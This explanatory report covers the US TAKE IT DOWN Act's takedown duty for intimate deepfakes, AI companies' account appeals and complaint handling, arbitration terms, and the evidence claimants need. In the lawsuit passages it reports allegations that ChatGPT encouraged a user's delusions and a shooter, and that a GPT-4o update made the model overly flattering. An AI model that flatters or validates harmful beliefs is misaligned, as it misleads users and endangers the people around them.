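The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) extended the notice-and-takedown model from copyright to intimate images published without the subject's consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. A platform that ignores a valid request to remove a fake nude image can face a fine, whereas platforms can choose whether to follow rulings from Europe's dispute settlement bodies.

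### What the victim files and what the platform must do

Suppose a man uses an app to generate a nude image of his former girlfriend from her holiday photographs, then posts it on a social network. She is a nurse, and her patients can find the image by searching for her name.

A request can be filed only by the person in the image or someone authorized to act for her, such as a child's parent. She must be identifiable from her face or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. Her written request must include a handwritten or electronic signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, and her contact details. She does not need an account on the network.

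A platform must remove an intimate image published without consent within 48 hours of receiving a valid request from the person it depicts. Within that time, it must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. These duties cover websites and apps that mainly host what the public posts, and sites that regularly publish this kind of image. They do not cover email, broadband providers, or sites, such as those of newspapers, where readers' comments are incidental.

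The removal section of the Act does not mention AI. It covers "intimate visual depictions", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency that enforces the removal duty, reads it as covering digital forgeries. The criminal section defines a digital forgery as an intimate depiction that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. It is less clear whether the removal duty covers a crude fake that fools nobody. According to Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, it probably does not cover fake pictures of someone in a bikini, which users of xAI's chatbot Grok made in large numbers at the start of 2026.

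Platforms can find copies by hashing, which turns an image file into a short code, much as Content ID turns a recording into a fingerprint. An ordinary hash changes if someone crops the picture or adds a caption. Perceptual hashing tolerates small changes, but Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the Act leaves "reasonable efforts" undefined, so platforms cannot be sure whether they must use it. If the man generates a new image instead of altering the old one, the nurse has to find it and file another request.

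### How it differs from copyright removal

Congress borrowed the outline of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act but left out several of its parts.

| | Copyright removal | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can file | Copyright owner or agent | Person depicted or agent |
| Sender's assurance | Good-faith belief, plus an oath that the sender may act for the owner | Good-faith belief, with no oath |
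| Deadline | "Expeditiously", with no set number of hours | 48 hours |
| Copies | Only the material that the notice identifies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Reply by the person who posted | Counter-notification, which can restore the material | None required |
| Penalty for a false request | Damages for a knowing lie, under section 512(f) | None |
| Protection for a mistaken removal | Yes, if the host also handles counter-notifications | Yes, if the host acted in good faith on apparent signs of unlawful publication |
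| If the host ignores a request | It loses its safe harbour, and the owner can sue | The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation |

Ignoring a copyright notice is not in itself illegal, but a platform that fails to reasonably comply with a request to remove an intimate image violates the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act gives the person depicted no new right to sue the platform, so they depend on the Federal Trade Commission to enforce it.

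The removal duty is also broader than the crime in the same Act. Publishing an adult's intimate image is not a crime under the Act if the image shows a matter of public concern, or if the person exposed themselves voluntarily in a public or commercial setting. The removal section has neither exception. A politician could therefore ask a platform to remove an explicit picture that reporters had published as evidence of misconduct. EFF objects that people could exploit this breadth by sending bad-faith requests to remove lawful speech.

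The meaning of a "valid" request is also uncertain. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives two readings. A request might be valid once it contains the required information, even if the platform hasn't checked it. Or it might be valid only if the image is an intimate picture published without consent, which the platform would have 48 hours to determine. Checking can be difficult because someone may have consented to one use of a picture but not another, or may have withdrawn consent later.

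The legal protection for mistaken removals fits the second reading better, since it covers only removals based on facts that make the unlawful publication "apparent". But a platform has little reason to worry about that limit, because users rarely win anything over a removed post. If a site loses $3 by removing a lawful image and has a one-in-100 chance of the full fine for leaving an unlawful one up, then by the threshold worked out earlier it saves money by removing any image with more than about a 0.6 per cent chance of being unlawful.

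The Act does not require proof of identity, so an impostor could sign a removal request as the person in the picture. Demanding a passport to prevent this would mean asking the victim for more private information at a difficult time.

### The first months of enforcement

The FTC (2026) began enforcement on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit, to remind them of the deadline. On 20 May the FTC (2026) warned a dozen companies whose "nudify" tools turn a clothed photograph into a nude one, because they appeared to give victims no way to request removal. The FTC made no formal finding in these letters and gave each company 48 hours to get in touch.

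Prosecutors have moved further than the FTC. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) reports a first conviction, another criminal case, and the seizure of two web domains that published AI-made intimate images. These cases are against people who publish the images and do not show whether large platforms obey the removal rule.

The FTC was still inviting complaints on 23 September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). There is no public count of the complaints it has received, and no platform is known to have been fined under the removal rule.

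In the week before the deadline, Indicator checked 16 platforms for *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* and found a way to report these images on all of them except Apple's App Store. Bluesky required people to have an account to report, although the FTC reminds companies that the Act also protects people without one. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, went through platforms' reporting systems as a survivor would and found that companies used inconsistent terms for the same abuse, so a victim may not know which menu option to choose. Indicator also reports that ads for paid removal services can push the free forms down in search results.

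A platform can provide a removal request form without acting on the requests it receives. The best test of whether platforms act on them predates the legal duty to remove such images. In 2024, researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright infringements and half as nudity shared without consent, according to Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes* (2026). X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks.

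Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If X had been acting on even one in five nudity reports, it would have left all 25 images up only about four times in 1,000. The images were similar, so the difference probably came from the procedure, and the copyright procedure was backed by a legal penalty. But the test covered one platform and used invented victims, and nobody has published a repeat since the Act took effect.

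Evidence of false requests is just as thin. The closest figures come from a voluntary scheme that Microsoft opened in July 2015. Windows Central's *Here's how Microsoft's crackdown on 'revenge porn' is going so far* reports that the scheme received 537 requests in six months and accepted 338 (63 per cent). Most of the rest did not concern intimate images shared without consent, so a platform that removed everything on request would have taken down a good deal of material outside the scheme's scope. The people who sent those requests may have been confused, or may have wanted other embarrassing material removed, so the refusals are weak evidence of deliberate lying.

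Platforms hold better evidence, but the Act does not require them to publish it. On the day enforcement began, Techdirt asked them to report how many requests they received and rejected, how long removals took, and how many images they later restored. Snap's June 2026 transparency report covers only the second half of 2025. A report on the first half of 2026 would cover only six weeks of the new duty, so useful figures may not appear until 2027.

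### Speed and safeguards

Victims' advocates defend the deadline because the harm is hard to undo. Anyone who sees the nurse's image in its first days can save it and repost it elsewhere. Victims also fear that the image will appear whenever an employer or a new partner looks them up. Before the Act, a platform could leave a report unanswered without breaking any federal rule. RAINN, an American organisation for survivors of sexual violence, welcomed the complaints website in *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) as a direct way to hold companies accountable.

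Other advocates worry that platforms will still do too little. In *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (Axios, 2026), Omny Miranda Martone of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association says the FTC might bring platforms' decisions into the open through a high-profile case. SWGfL, a British charity that supports victims, calls the Act primarily reactive, because images can circulate again after a platform removes them.

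Civil-liberties groups expect platforms to remove lawful material without reviewing it, because the law imposes a deadline and a fine and protects platforms that remove material by mistake. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that the incentive is "just remove it, remove it, remove it". She is most concerned about trans people, sex workers who post consensual pictures, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Pfefferkorn also expects the FTC to go easier on platforms close to the administration, X in particular.

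The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, shares some of these doubts. *How the TAKE IT DOWN Act Enforces the Removal of Illegal Content* quotes its view that the takedown provision is "highly susceptible to misuse" and will probably be counter-productive for victims. False requests could, for example, fill the queue and delay the real ones.

Both sides have a reasonable point about the missing counter-notification. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) suggests that Congress may have left it out on purpose, to avoid hurting victims a second time. If the copyright rule applied, the man who posted the nurse's image could have it back online after ten business days unless she sued him, which few victims could afford to do.

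A platform could also correct mistakes without a counter-notification by hiding an image within 48 hours, telling the person who posted it, and considering any objection while the image stays hidden. A sex worker whose rival had impersonated her could then show that the account and the pictures were hers, and would lose some days of income but not the pictures. The delay would not harm the nurse. European users already have a right to an internal appeal of this kind, and the American Act does not stop platforms from offering one.

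Penalizing false requests is a harder choice because a frightened victim may not file if she thinks a mistake could cost her money. A rule that penalizes only knowing lies, as copyright law does, would put few honest victims at risk, but its record in copyright suggests it would also catch few liars. Prompt appeals would probably do more for people whose lawful pictures are taken down, and publishing the number of reversals would show whether the critics' fears were justified.

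### Finding a face on YouTube

The nurse has to find each image herself. YouTube's likeness detection searches for any realistic fake of an enrolled person's face, intimate or not. YouTube opened it in October 2025 to creators in its advertising programme.

A creator enrols by supplying a government photo ID and a short video of their face. Software compares the face with new uploads and lists possible matches, much as Content ID compares uploads with a label's recordings. The creator can ask YouTube to remove a video, file a copyright request if it copies their footage, or leave it alone. Some matches will be genuine clips of the creator, which the rules on AI fakes do not cover.

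Unlike a Content ID claim, a likeness match has no effect on a video until the creator asks YouTube to remove the video. YouTube then decides under its privacy rules, considering factors such as whether the video is realistic, whether it has an AI label, whether viewers can identify the person, and whether it is parody or satire. It also considers whether a fake shows a well-known person committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate. YouTube can judge many of these points by watching the video.

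In March 2026 YouTube executives said that the number of removal requests was very low and that most of the videos found were harmless. That is plausible for established creators, who attract fan edits and jokes as well as scams. But their account is a poor guide to what would happen if YouTube searched for everyone's likeness, and it does not show how often YouTube refuses a request.

The NO FAKES bill, which members of both houses of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would write a similar idea into law. People would gain a right to control realistic digital replicas of their face and voice, and could sue anyone who published one without permission. Hosts would keep their protection from liability if they removed a replica as soon as technically and practically feasible after a notice and used digital fingerprints to remove further copies. Anyone who knowingly sent a false notice would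 owe damages. The bill makes exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody.

YouTube supports the bill, which would suit a company that already has matching software. EFF opposes it, partly because it expects the filters to catch lawful videos. That risk is greater here than with the nurse's image, because a comedian may have a good reason to publish a fake speech by a senator, while almost nobody has a good reason to publish a fake nude of a private person.

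### What removal does not reach

Removal limits further harm but does not compensate the victim for harm already done. If the network removed the image on time, it would owe the nurse nothing for lost shifts or therapy bills. If it missed the deadline, any civil penalty would go to the government. The FTC could in principle ask a court to order payments to victims, as it can for other rule violations, but the nurse could not force it to.

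The Act orders restitution only when a court convicts the person who published the image. The nurse may have other routes. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), explains that federal law already lets victims sue over real intimate images, but courts have not yet settled whether that covers digital forgeries. New York allows suits over both. NCOSE, a campaign group, has urged the House to support the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let survivors sue over AI-made images. All these routes require her to identify the man, and he must have money to pay her.

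Her request also goes to the site that hosts the image, not to the company whose software made it. A nudify service can come under the removal duty if it regularly makes such images available, as the FTC assumed in its warning letters to the dozen companies. Even then, the duty only requires the company to take down images on its service after a request, not to stop making them. If the app generates the image privately and the man posts it elsewhere, the app's maker may never learn of her complaint.

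Advertising platforms can make these tools harder to find. Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for nudify apps between November 2025 and January 2026, and sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued to block the ban. In *nudify*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but thinks the law is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad.

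Courts are now considering whether a toolmaker owes victims anything. *csam* (Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, 2026) collects reports of people suing xAI over intimate images that Grok made of them without consent. In July 2026, xAI sued a Grok user over illegal images made with the tool.

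## How AI companies handle complaints and claims against them now

Requests to remove fake images go to the sites that host them, but the companies that run general-purpose chatbots also accept some complaints. Users can appeal account closures, anyone can report another person's use of the chatbot, and people who have suffered a loss can bring a legal claim.

### Appeals against closed accounts

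Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, closes accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for sign-ups from places it does not serve and for breaches of its terms. According to an Anthropic help page, a banned user can appeal by logging in to the account and filling in a form, which the company's safety team reviews, though replies are taking longer than normal. This appeal process fits one of the principles that the Oversight Board proposed in June 2026, that banned users should be able to appeal after they lose access. Users can also download their data or delete the account, although Anthropic may restrict the download depending on the violation.

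Anthropic (2026) published totals for the second half of 2025 in January, and a July update from Anthropic (2026) added the next six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

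Anthropic closed nearly eight times as many accounts in the second period as in the first. Banned users were no more likely to appeal, but those who did were three times as likely to win. The company gives no reason for either change.

The reversal rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes. A company that bans 11 million accounts in six months must rely heavily on software, and a badly set filter can catch many innocent users at once. Reviewers may also have become more lenient, or the mix of bans may have changed. A user banned because Anthropic wrongly placed them in an unsupported country may be able to prove where they live, while a user banned for their conversations has little new evidence to offer. If location bans grew fastest, the reversal rate could rise without any change in the quality of the first decisions.

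A backlog alone could also produce the rise. Anthropic does not state whether it counts a reversal in the period when the user appealed or the period when it decided the appeal. If 9.7 per cent of appeals deserved to succeed in each period, about 5,050 of the 2025 appeals would have succeeded. The published totals would look as they do now if Anthropic decided 3,350 of those only after the new year.

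The totals combine bans for every reason, and they count accounts rather than people, so one spammer can be counted many times. They do not show how many appeals are pending, how long decisions take, or whether a person or a program makes them. The reversal rates measure how often appeals succeed, not how often bans are wrong. The number of wrongful bans in early 2026 could be 42,000 if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, or about 1.2 million if those users appealed no more often than anyone else.

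OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is harder to assess. The headline figures on its *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material, not bans or appeals. Users can appeal by email or through customer support. On its *Transparency and content moderation* page, OpenAI says only that it "may" give a user its reasons and "may" reassess the decision.

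European law requires more disclosure, but the results are difficult to compare. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company publishes its complaint data in separate spreadsheets, which cover EU users of ChatGPT, its search function, its catalogue of custom chatbots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions, and it counts two actions over one piece of content separately. Anthropic reports on a different period and only on the features of Claude that fall under the Act. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) notes that the EU's template does not always suit a service like Claude. Neither company's European figures can therefore be compared with Anthropic's worldwide total of 11.4 million bans.

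More disclosure may follow. Search Engine Journal reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, after OpenAI estimated that its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, above the 45 million threshold. OpenAI has four months from notification to meet the additional duties that come with the designation.

A successful appeal restores the user's account. It does not compensate the user for lost work or help anyone the user harmed.

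### Reports from people a user has harmed

OpenAI lets people report content inside ChatGPT, in its store of custom chatbots, and through a public web form. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT's reporting system and concluded that it fell short of baseline expectations, according to Brandstätter (2025), in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*. Outsiders rarely learn what happens to an individual report.

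In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its handling of her ex-boyfriend, who she says used ChatGPT to stalk her. Her lawsuit describes in unusual detail how OpenAI dealt with his account, which she knows because he blind-copied her on emails, including his exchanges with the company. She cannot see his conversations with ChatGPT.

In her complaint, she alleges that after months of heavy ChatGPT use he came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea, and that the chatbot encouraged him. After she ended the relationship, he used it to produce dozens of mock psychological reports about her, with numerical scores for her character, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

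The emails she quotes show that OpenAI reversed its decision within a day. On 28 August 2025 it closed the man's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day the company told him that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would consider no further appeals. On 29 August it apologized and said it had closed the account incorrectly, but did not explain what had changed. He then demanded the return of his paid subscription and included a link to one of his reports, which gave the woman's full name, and OpenAI replied about how to log in.

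She also alleges that a member of OpenAI's safety staff restored the account even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". The quoted emails do not show who made the decision. She found the title in a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, four weeks after the account was restored, so the conversation may not have existed when OpenAI reviewed the account. In Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, the lawyer Nathan Mubasher says that a human decision made with full information would be much harder to defend than the chatbot's behaviour. It therefore matters whether a person reviewed the account and, if so, what they saw.

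Another title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", also sounds violent, but a law professor's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), suggests it probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women deprives the fetus of oxygen. If the weapons flag rested on material like that, OpenAI may have been right to withdraw the flag. The appeal would still have been a poor test of whether he should have the account, because it concerned weapons, while he was using ChatGPT to harass someone.

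The woman wrote to OpenAI on 13 November 2025. She gave the man's name and email address, described the reports, asked the company to ban him permanently and offered further documents. The next day a support worker who signed as "Jomar" called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and wrote that OpenAI was carefully reviewing it. She alleges that she heard nothing more. Over the following weeks the man left her threatening voicemails and, she alleges, used ChatGPT to encode a death threat that he sent to her family.

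Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The court ordered his release on 8 April because the state had taken too long to transfer him. Her lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers that day and sued the next day.

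OpenAI told the court it suspended the alleged stalker's account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If the plaintiff, Jane Doe, is right, she had informed the company five months earlier. According to *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), OpenAI offered on 9 April to suspend the account, after her lawyers had told the company they would seek an order.

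She asked the court for several things:

- a block on the man's access, including through new accounts
- a warning to her if he tried to return
- warnings to the police and to anyone else his conversations showed to be in danger
- copies of his chat logs

On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the logs to her legal team by 17 April. Bloomberg Government's report mentions no order on the warnings. Since OpenAI had already suspended the account, the order mainly prevented it from reversing its decision again and gave her lawyers evidence she had been unable to get.

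The order does not establish that OpenAI was negligent, or even that her version of events is accurate. For a temporary order, a California judge weighs the claimant's chance of winning at trial against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Suspending one account does OpenAI almost no harm, while wrongly refusing the order could have put her in danger.

The man was not a party to the case, and nobody spoke for him at the hearing. OpenAI's lawyers raised his right to free speech, citing a Supreme Court decision against barring people from internet platforms. The Volokh Conspiracy shares the concern but notes that OpenAI could have cut him off on its own without raising a constitutional problem. A company using a private procedure can therefore act more freely than a court, but it also has less obligation to hear the person accused. That matters because some reports will be false.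 An angry former partner could invent a stalking complaint to get someone's account closed.

OpenAI could have checked this report more easily than YouTube can decide who owns a song. If the man had written the psychological reports with ChatGPT, his account should have contained them, with the woman's name in the text. Checking would have meant reading his private conversations, but OpenAI had already told him that it had reviewed his account.

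A report can also matter later in court. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes the company's defence that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A company's claim that it could not have known is much weaker if a named victim has written to it.

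In a statement on the San Francisco case, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI pointed to improvements in how ChatGPT responds to signs of mental distress but did not address what had happened to the woman's report in November.

### What users agree to

The woman in San Francisco could go straight to a judge because she was not suing as a customer. Most ChatGPT users would instead go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker hears the dispute and gives a binding ruling. Users and the company agree to this, and give up a jury trial, under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

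Suppose a subscriber in Ohio follows ChatGPT's mistaken advice about a tax deadline and has to pay a $900 penalty. She must first notify OpenAI through a form and allow 60 days for an informal settlement. If that fails, she can file for arbitration with a company called National Arbitration and Mediation. One arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a California lawyer, will hear the case, by video if possible. She may go to a small claims court instead. She could also have avoided arbitration by filling in an opt-out form within 30 days of opening her account, although few people are likely to think about a lawsuit then.

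These terms pause the deadline for bringing her claim during the informal stage, and OpenAI will not ask her to pay its legal costs unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. But the terms also limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what she paid in the previous 12 months. If she pays $20 a month, the limit is $240, so she could still be $660 out of pocket even if she wins completely. She has also agreed not to treat the chatbot's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

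Not all AI companies require arbitration. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) send disputes to the state or federal courts in San Francisco. An open court has advantages, but a subscriber in Ohio is unlikely to sue in California over $900. Anthropic's liability limit is also lower, at $100 or six months' fees, or $120 for someone paying $20 a month. Both companies acknowledge that some laws prohibit such limits, so a court might disregard them, particularly after a serious injury.

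Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, set a stricter time limit on claims. Terms.Law (2026), an automated review of the company's terms as they stood in July, lists a one-year limit, along with arbitration and a ban on class actions. A parent could easily take a year to discover what a chatbot has been telling a child.

### Who the clause binds

An arbitration clause is part of a contract, so it applies only to people who agreed to it. It may be unclear whether even an adult user did. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that California courts look for notice of the terms and some act that shows acceptance. Clicking a box marked "I agree" is good evidence of both. ChatGPT's home page instead has a notice that users agree to the terms by sending a message. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that someone could send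 a question without reading the notice, and thinks a court might not enforce the terms.

Children raise a further difficulty because American law generally lets minors back out of contracts. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, Doe (2025), a mother using the same pseudonym as the woman in San Francisco, described her family's lawsuit against Character.AI over harm to her son. She said the company had forced the family into arbitration under a contract that he had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. She also said the company had made clear that the alternative was years of appeals.

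Character.AI disputes part of this. Ars Technica's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* quotes a spokesperson who denied that the company had ever offered her $100 or asserted that its liability to her was limited to that amount. One of her lawyers replied by citing terms that set the limit at the greater of $100 or what the boy had paid. The two accounts could both be accurate if the company relied on the arbitration clause but had not yet invoked the cap in the same contract.

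In a Texas lawsuit over the effects of Character.AI's chatbots on minors, a court paused one child's claims for arbitration. The plaintiff later reported that the arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause did not cover the claims, and a federal magistrate judge let the claims proceed in October 2025 (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). The outcome does not bind other arbitrators, who may read the same clause differently.

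People who never accepted an AI company's terms are in the strongest position to refuse arbitration. The solar contractor did not agree to arbitrate just because a chatbot's answer was about him. But OpenAI's clause covers "any claims arising out of or relating to" its services, including claims that arose before the user accepted the terms. If the contractor had a ChatGPT account for writing price quotes, OpenAI could argue that the clause also covered his complaint about what ChatGPT told other people. It is unclear whether a court would accept that argument.

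OpenAI has tried to use the clause against its users. After a data breach in November 2025 at Mixpanel, an outside company that held some information about OpenAI's customers, users sued both companies. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reports that OpenAI asked the court to send the users to individual arbitration, but the users dropped the case before responding, so the judge never ruled on the request. In September 2026, a judge did rule on arbitration in a case against Microsoft, which ChatGPT users had accused of harming OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the federal judge in California refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the proposed class's antitrust claim.

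### Class actions and mass arbitration

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. OpenAI's terms prohibit class actions, and for small losses that ban may matter more than the choice between a judge and an arbitrator. If a company overcharges a million subscribers by $30 each, hardly any will bring a case alone, and the company keeps nearly all of the $30 million.

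A lawsuit filed in May 2026 could test the ban on class actions. The plaintiff accuses OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT, and seeks to represent millions of users. The privacy laws cited in the suit allow $5,000 for each violation, so a class of one million people would put at least $5 billion at stake. If the terms are enforceable, the plaintiff will have to pursue an individual claim in private.

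Lawyers have responded to such bans with mass arbitration, in which they sign up thousands of people and file a separate case for each at about the same time. This works because companies often pay most of the fees in consumer arbitration. If the fees were $2,000 a case, ten thousand cases would cost the company $20 million before any arbitrator considered whether the complaints were justified, which gives it a strong reason to settle.

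OpenAI's terms reduce that pressure. If at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. Grouping the 10,000 cases into 200 batches would cut the fees to $400,000. Claimants may also get a decision sooner, since 200 hearings take less time than 10,000. But batching does not replace a class action, because only people who file a claim can recover anything.

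The best-known evidence on how consumers fare in arbitration comes from disputes over financial products such as credit cards and payday loans. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Arbitration Study* (2015) examined cases filed in 2010 and 2011. Arbitrators ruled on consumers' own claims in 158 of them and awarded relief in 32, averaging $5,389. Class settlements paid about $1.1 billion over five years to at least 34 million people, or roughly $32 each.

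Supporters of arbitration emphasize the $5,389, and opponents emphasize the 34 million. The $5,389 leaves out the people who lost. Spread over all 158 consumers, the awards average about $1,090, still much more than $32. But the people who filed probably had larger losses than the average class member, and many other cases settled on private terms. Arbitration can probably be worthwhile for someone who lost several thousand dollars, but it is probably nearly useless for someone who lost $30.

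Unlike a support desk, arbitration gives a person with a serious claim against an AI company a decision-maker who works outside the company and would not have to pay any award. But it shares a weakness with the domain-name panels, because the company chose the arbitration provider when it wrote the contract and may bring it many more cases. Confidentiality is another concern. If 50 families had the same complaint about a chatbot, the company would know about all of them, while each family might think its case was the only one.

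### The evidence the company holds

A claimant has to show what the system did, that it caused the loss and, for many legal claims, what the company knew. The company holds most of this evidence.

| Evidence | What it could prove | What a claimant can get without the company's help or a court order |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | What the system told the user | The user's own logs, if they still exist |
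| Exact model version and settings | Whether a known fault was present | Perhaps the model's name |
| Safety flags | Whether the company had a warning | Notices sent to the account holder |
| Reviewers' notes | Why the company acted or did not | Nothing |
| Other people's reports | When the company first knew | Only the claimant's own report |

The subscriber in Ohio can at least download her conversation about the tax deadline. She should do it early, because a user who is banned before making a claim could lose the evidence for it. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to delete a user's data when it terminates an account.

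Families may have more difficulty obtaining a user's conversations. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's death, told the Senate hearing that she had trouble getting his. The company's spokesperson told Ars Technica that it had never denied her access to his chat logs, and suggested that she should have "her son's last chat". A lawyer who represents the mother in the $100 dispute supported Garcia's account. The last chat alone would show little about how months of earlier conversations had affected him.

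The model's name is not enough to identify how it behaved. The woman in San Francisco blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, so its behaviour changed noticeably within a month under the same name. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, two months before she sued, so an expert could no longer test it by asking the public version of ChatGPT the same questions. Even with the old model, the answers might differ, because ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations.

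Safety flags help prove that a company knew about a danger, but they can mislead on their own. The weapons flag on the ex-boyfriend's account might mean that OpenAI had good reason to think he was dangerous, or that its software had misread eccentric writing about breathing. The reviewers' notes from 28 and 29 August would probably show which. The woman has only the emails he happened to copy to her, and would have had nothing if he had been more careful.

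Courts can compel a company to hand over such records. In a copyright case brought by newspapers and authors, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve its models' inputs and outputs. The company called the order "sweeping" and "invasive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The same judge later ordered it to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI can evidently find and supply conversations on a very large scale. But the plaintiffs included some of the largest newspapers in the United States, which could afford to argue about records for years.

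The police can also request the content of users' accounts. OpenAI received 146 such requests from governments in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests. The woman in San Francisco alleges, based on belief rather than direct knowledge, that the company gave prosecutors no help with her ex-boyfriend's case.

OpenAI's privacy concern has some basis. The ex-boyfriend's logs contain his thoughts during a mental health crisis and may name people who don't know he wrote about them. Judge Kahn ordered the logs sent to the woman's legal team, so her lawyers could use them without OpenAI publishing them.

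The solar contractor's case would be harder still, because the chatbot made the false accusation in conversations with people he has never met. To prove how much business he lost, he would need to know how many potential customers in Minnesota had asked about his company and received that answer, and only the company that runs the chatbot could count them.

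## Designing a grievance mechanism for AI harms

A single design is unlikely to suit all claimants. To prove his losses, the solar contractor needs records that belong to the company he accuses, but those losses may be large enough to interest a lawyer. Someone whose AI agent wastes $30 needs a procedure that costs almost nothing to use, and a bereaved family needs one that can compel a company to answer.

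### Tests for a company's own procedure

The usual standard for company complaint procedures comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which do not bind companies. Principle 31 lists eight criteria.

| Criterion | What it asks of the procedure |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it serves trust it, and someone answers for its fairness |
| Accessible | Those people know it exists and get help with obstacles such as language |
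| Predictable | It has known steps, with a rough time for each |
| Equitable | Claimants can get the information and advice they need to argue their case |
| Transparent | It keeps the parties informed and publishes how well it performs |
| Rights-compatible | Its outcomes respect human rights |
| A source of learning | The company uses complaints to prevent further harm |
| Based on dialogue | The company consults users about the design and looks for agreed solutions |

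The criteria set no minimums, so a company could call its procedure predictable while allowing itself a year to reply. The commentary on Principle 31 is stricter about who decides. It says a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. The company should try to reach agreement with the claimant, and an independent third party should rule if they fail. The principles also say companies should not use their own procedures to keep people out of court. Shift, a non-profit that works on the principles, describes company procedures as a complement to public ones.

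There is still a good argument for a company procedure. *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2021), from the UN human rights office, argues that a prompt response from the company will often be the quickest route to a remedy. That is plausible for a refund. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) accepts that company procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they cannot give a company the right to govern people who never authorised it. Abiri wants an impartial second review, with published timelines and remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it.

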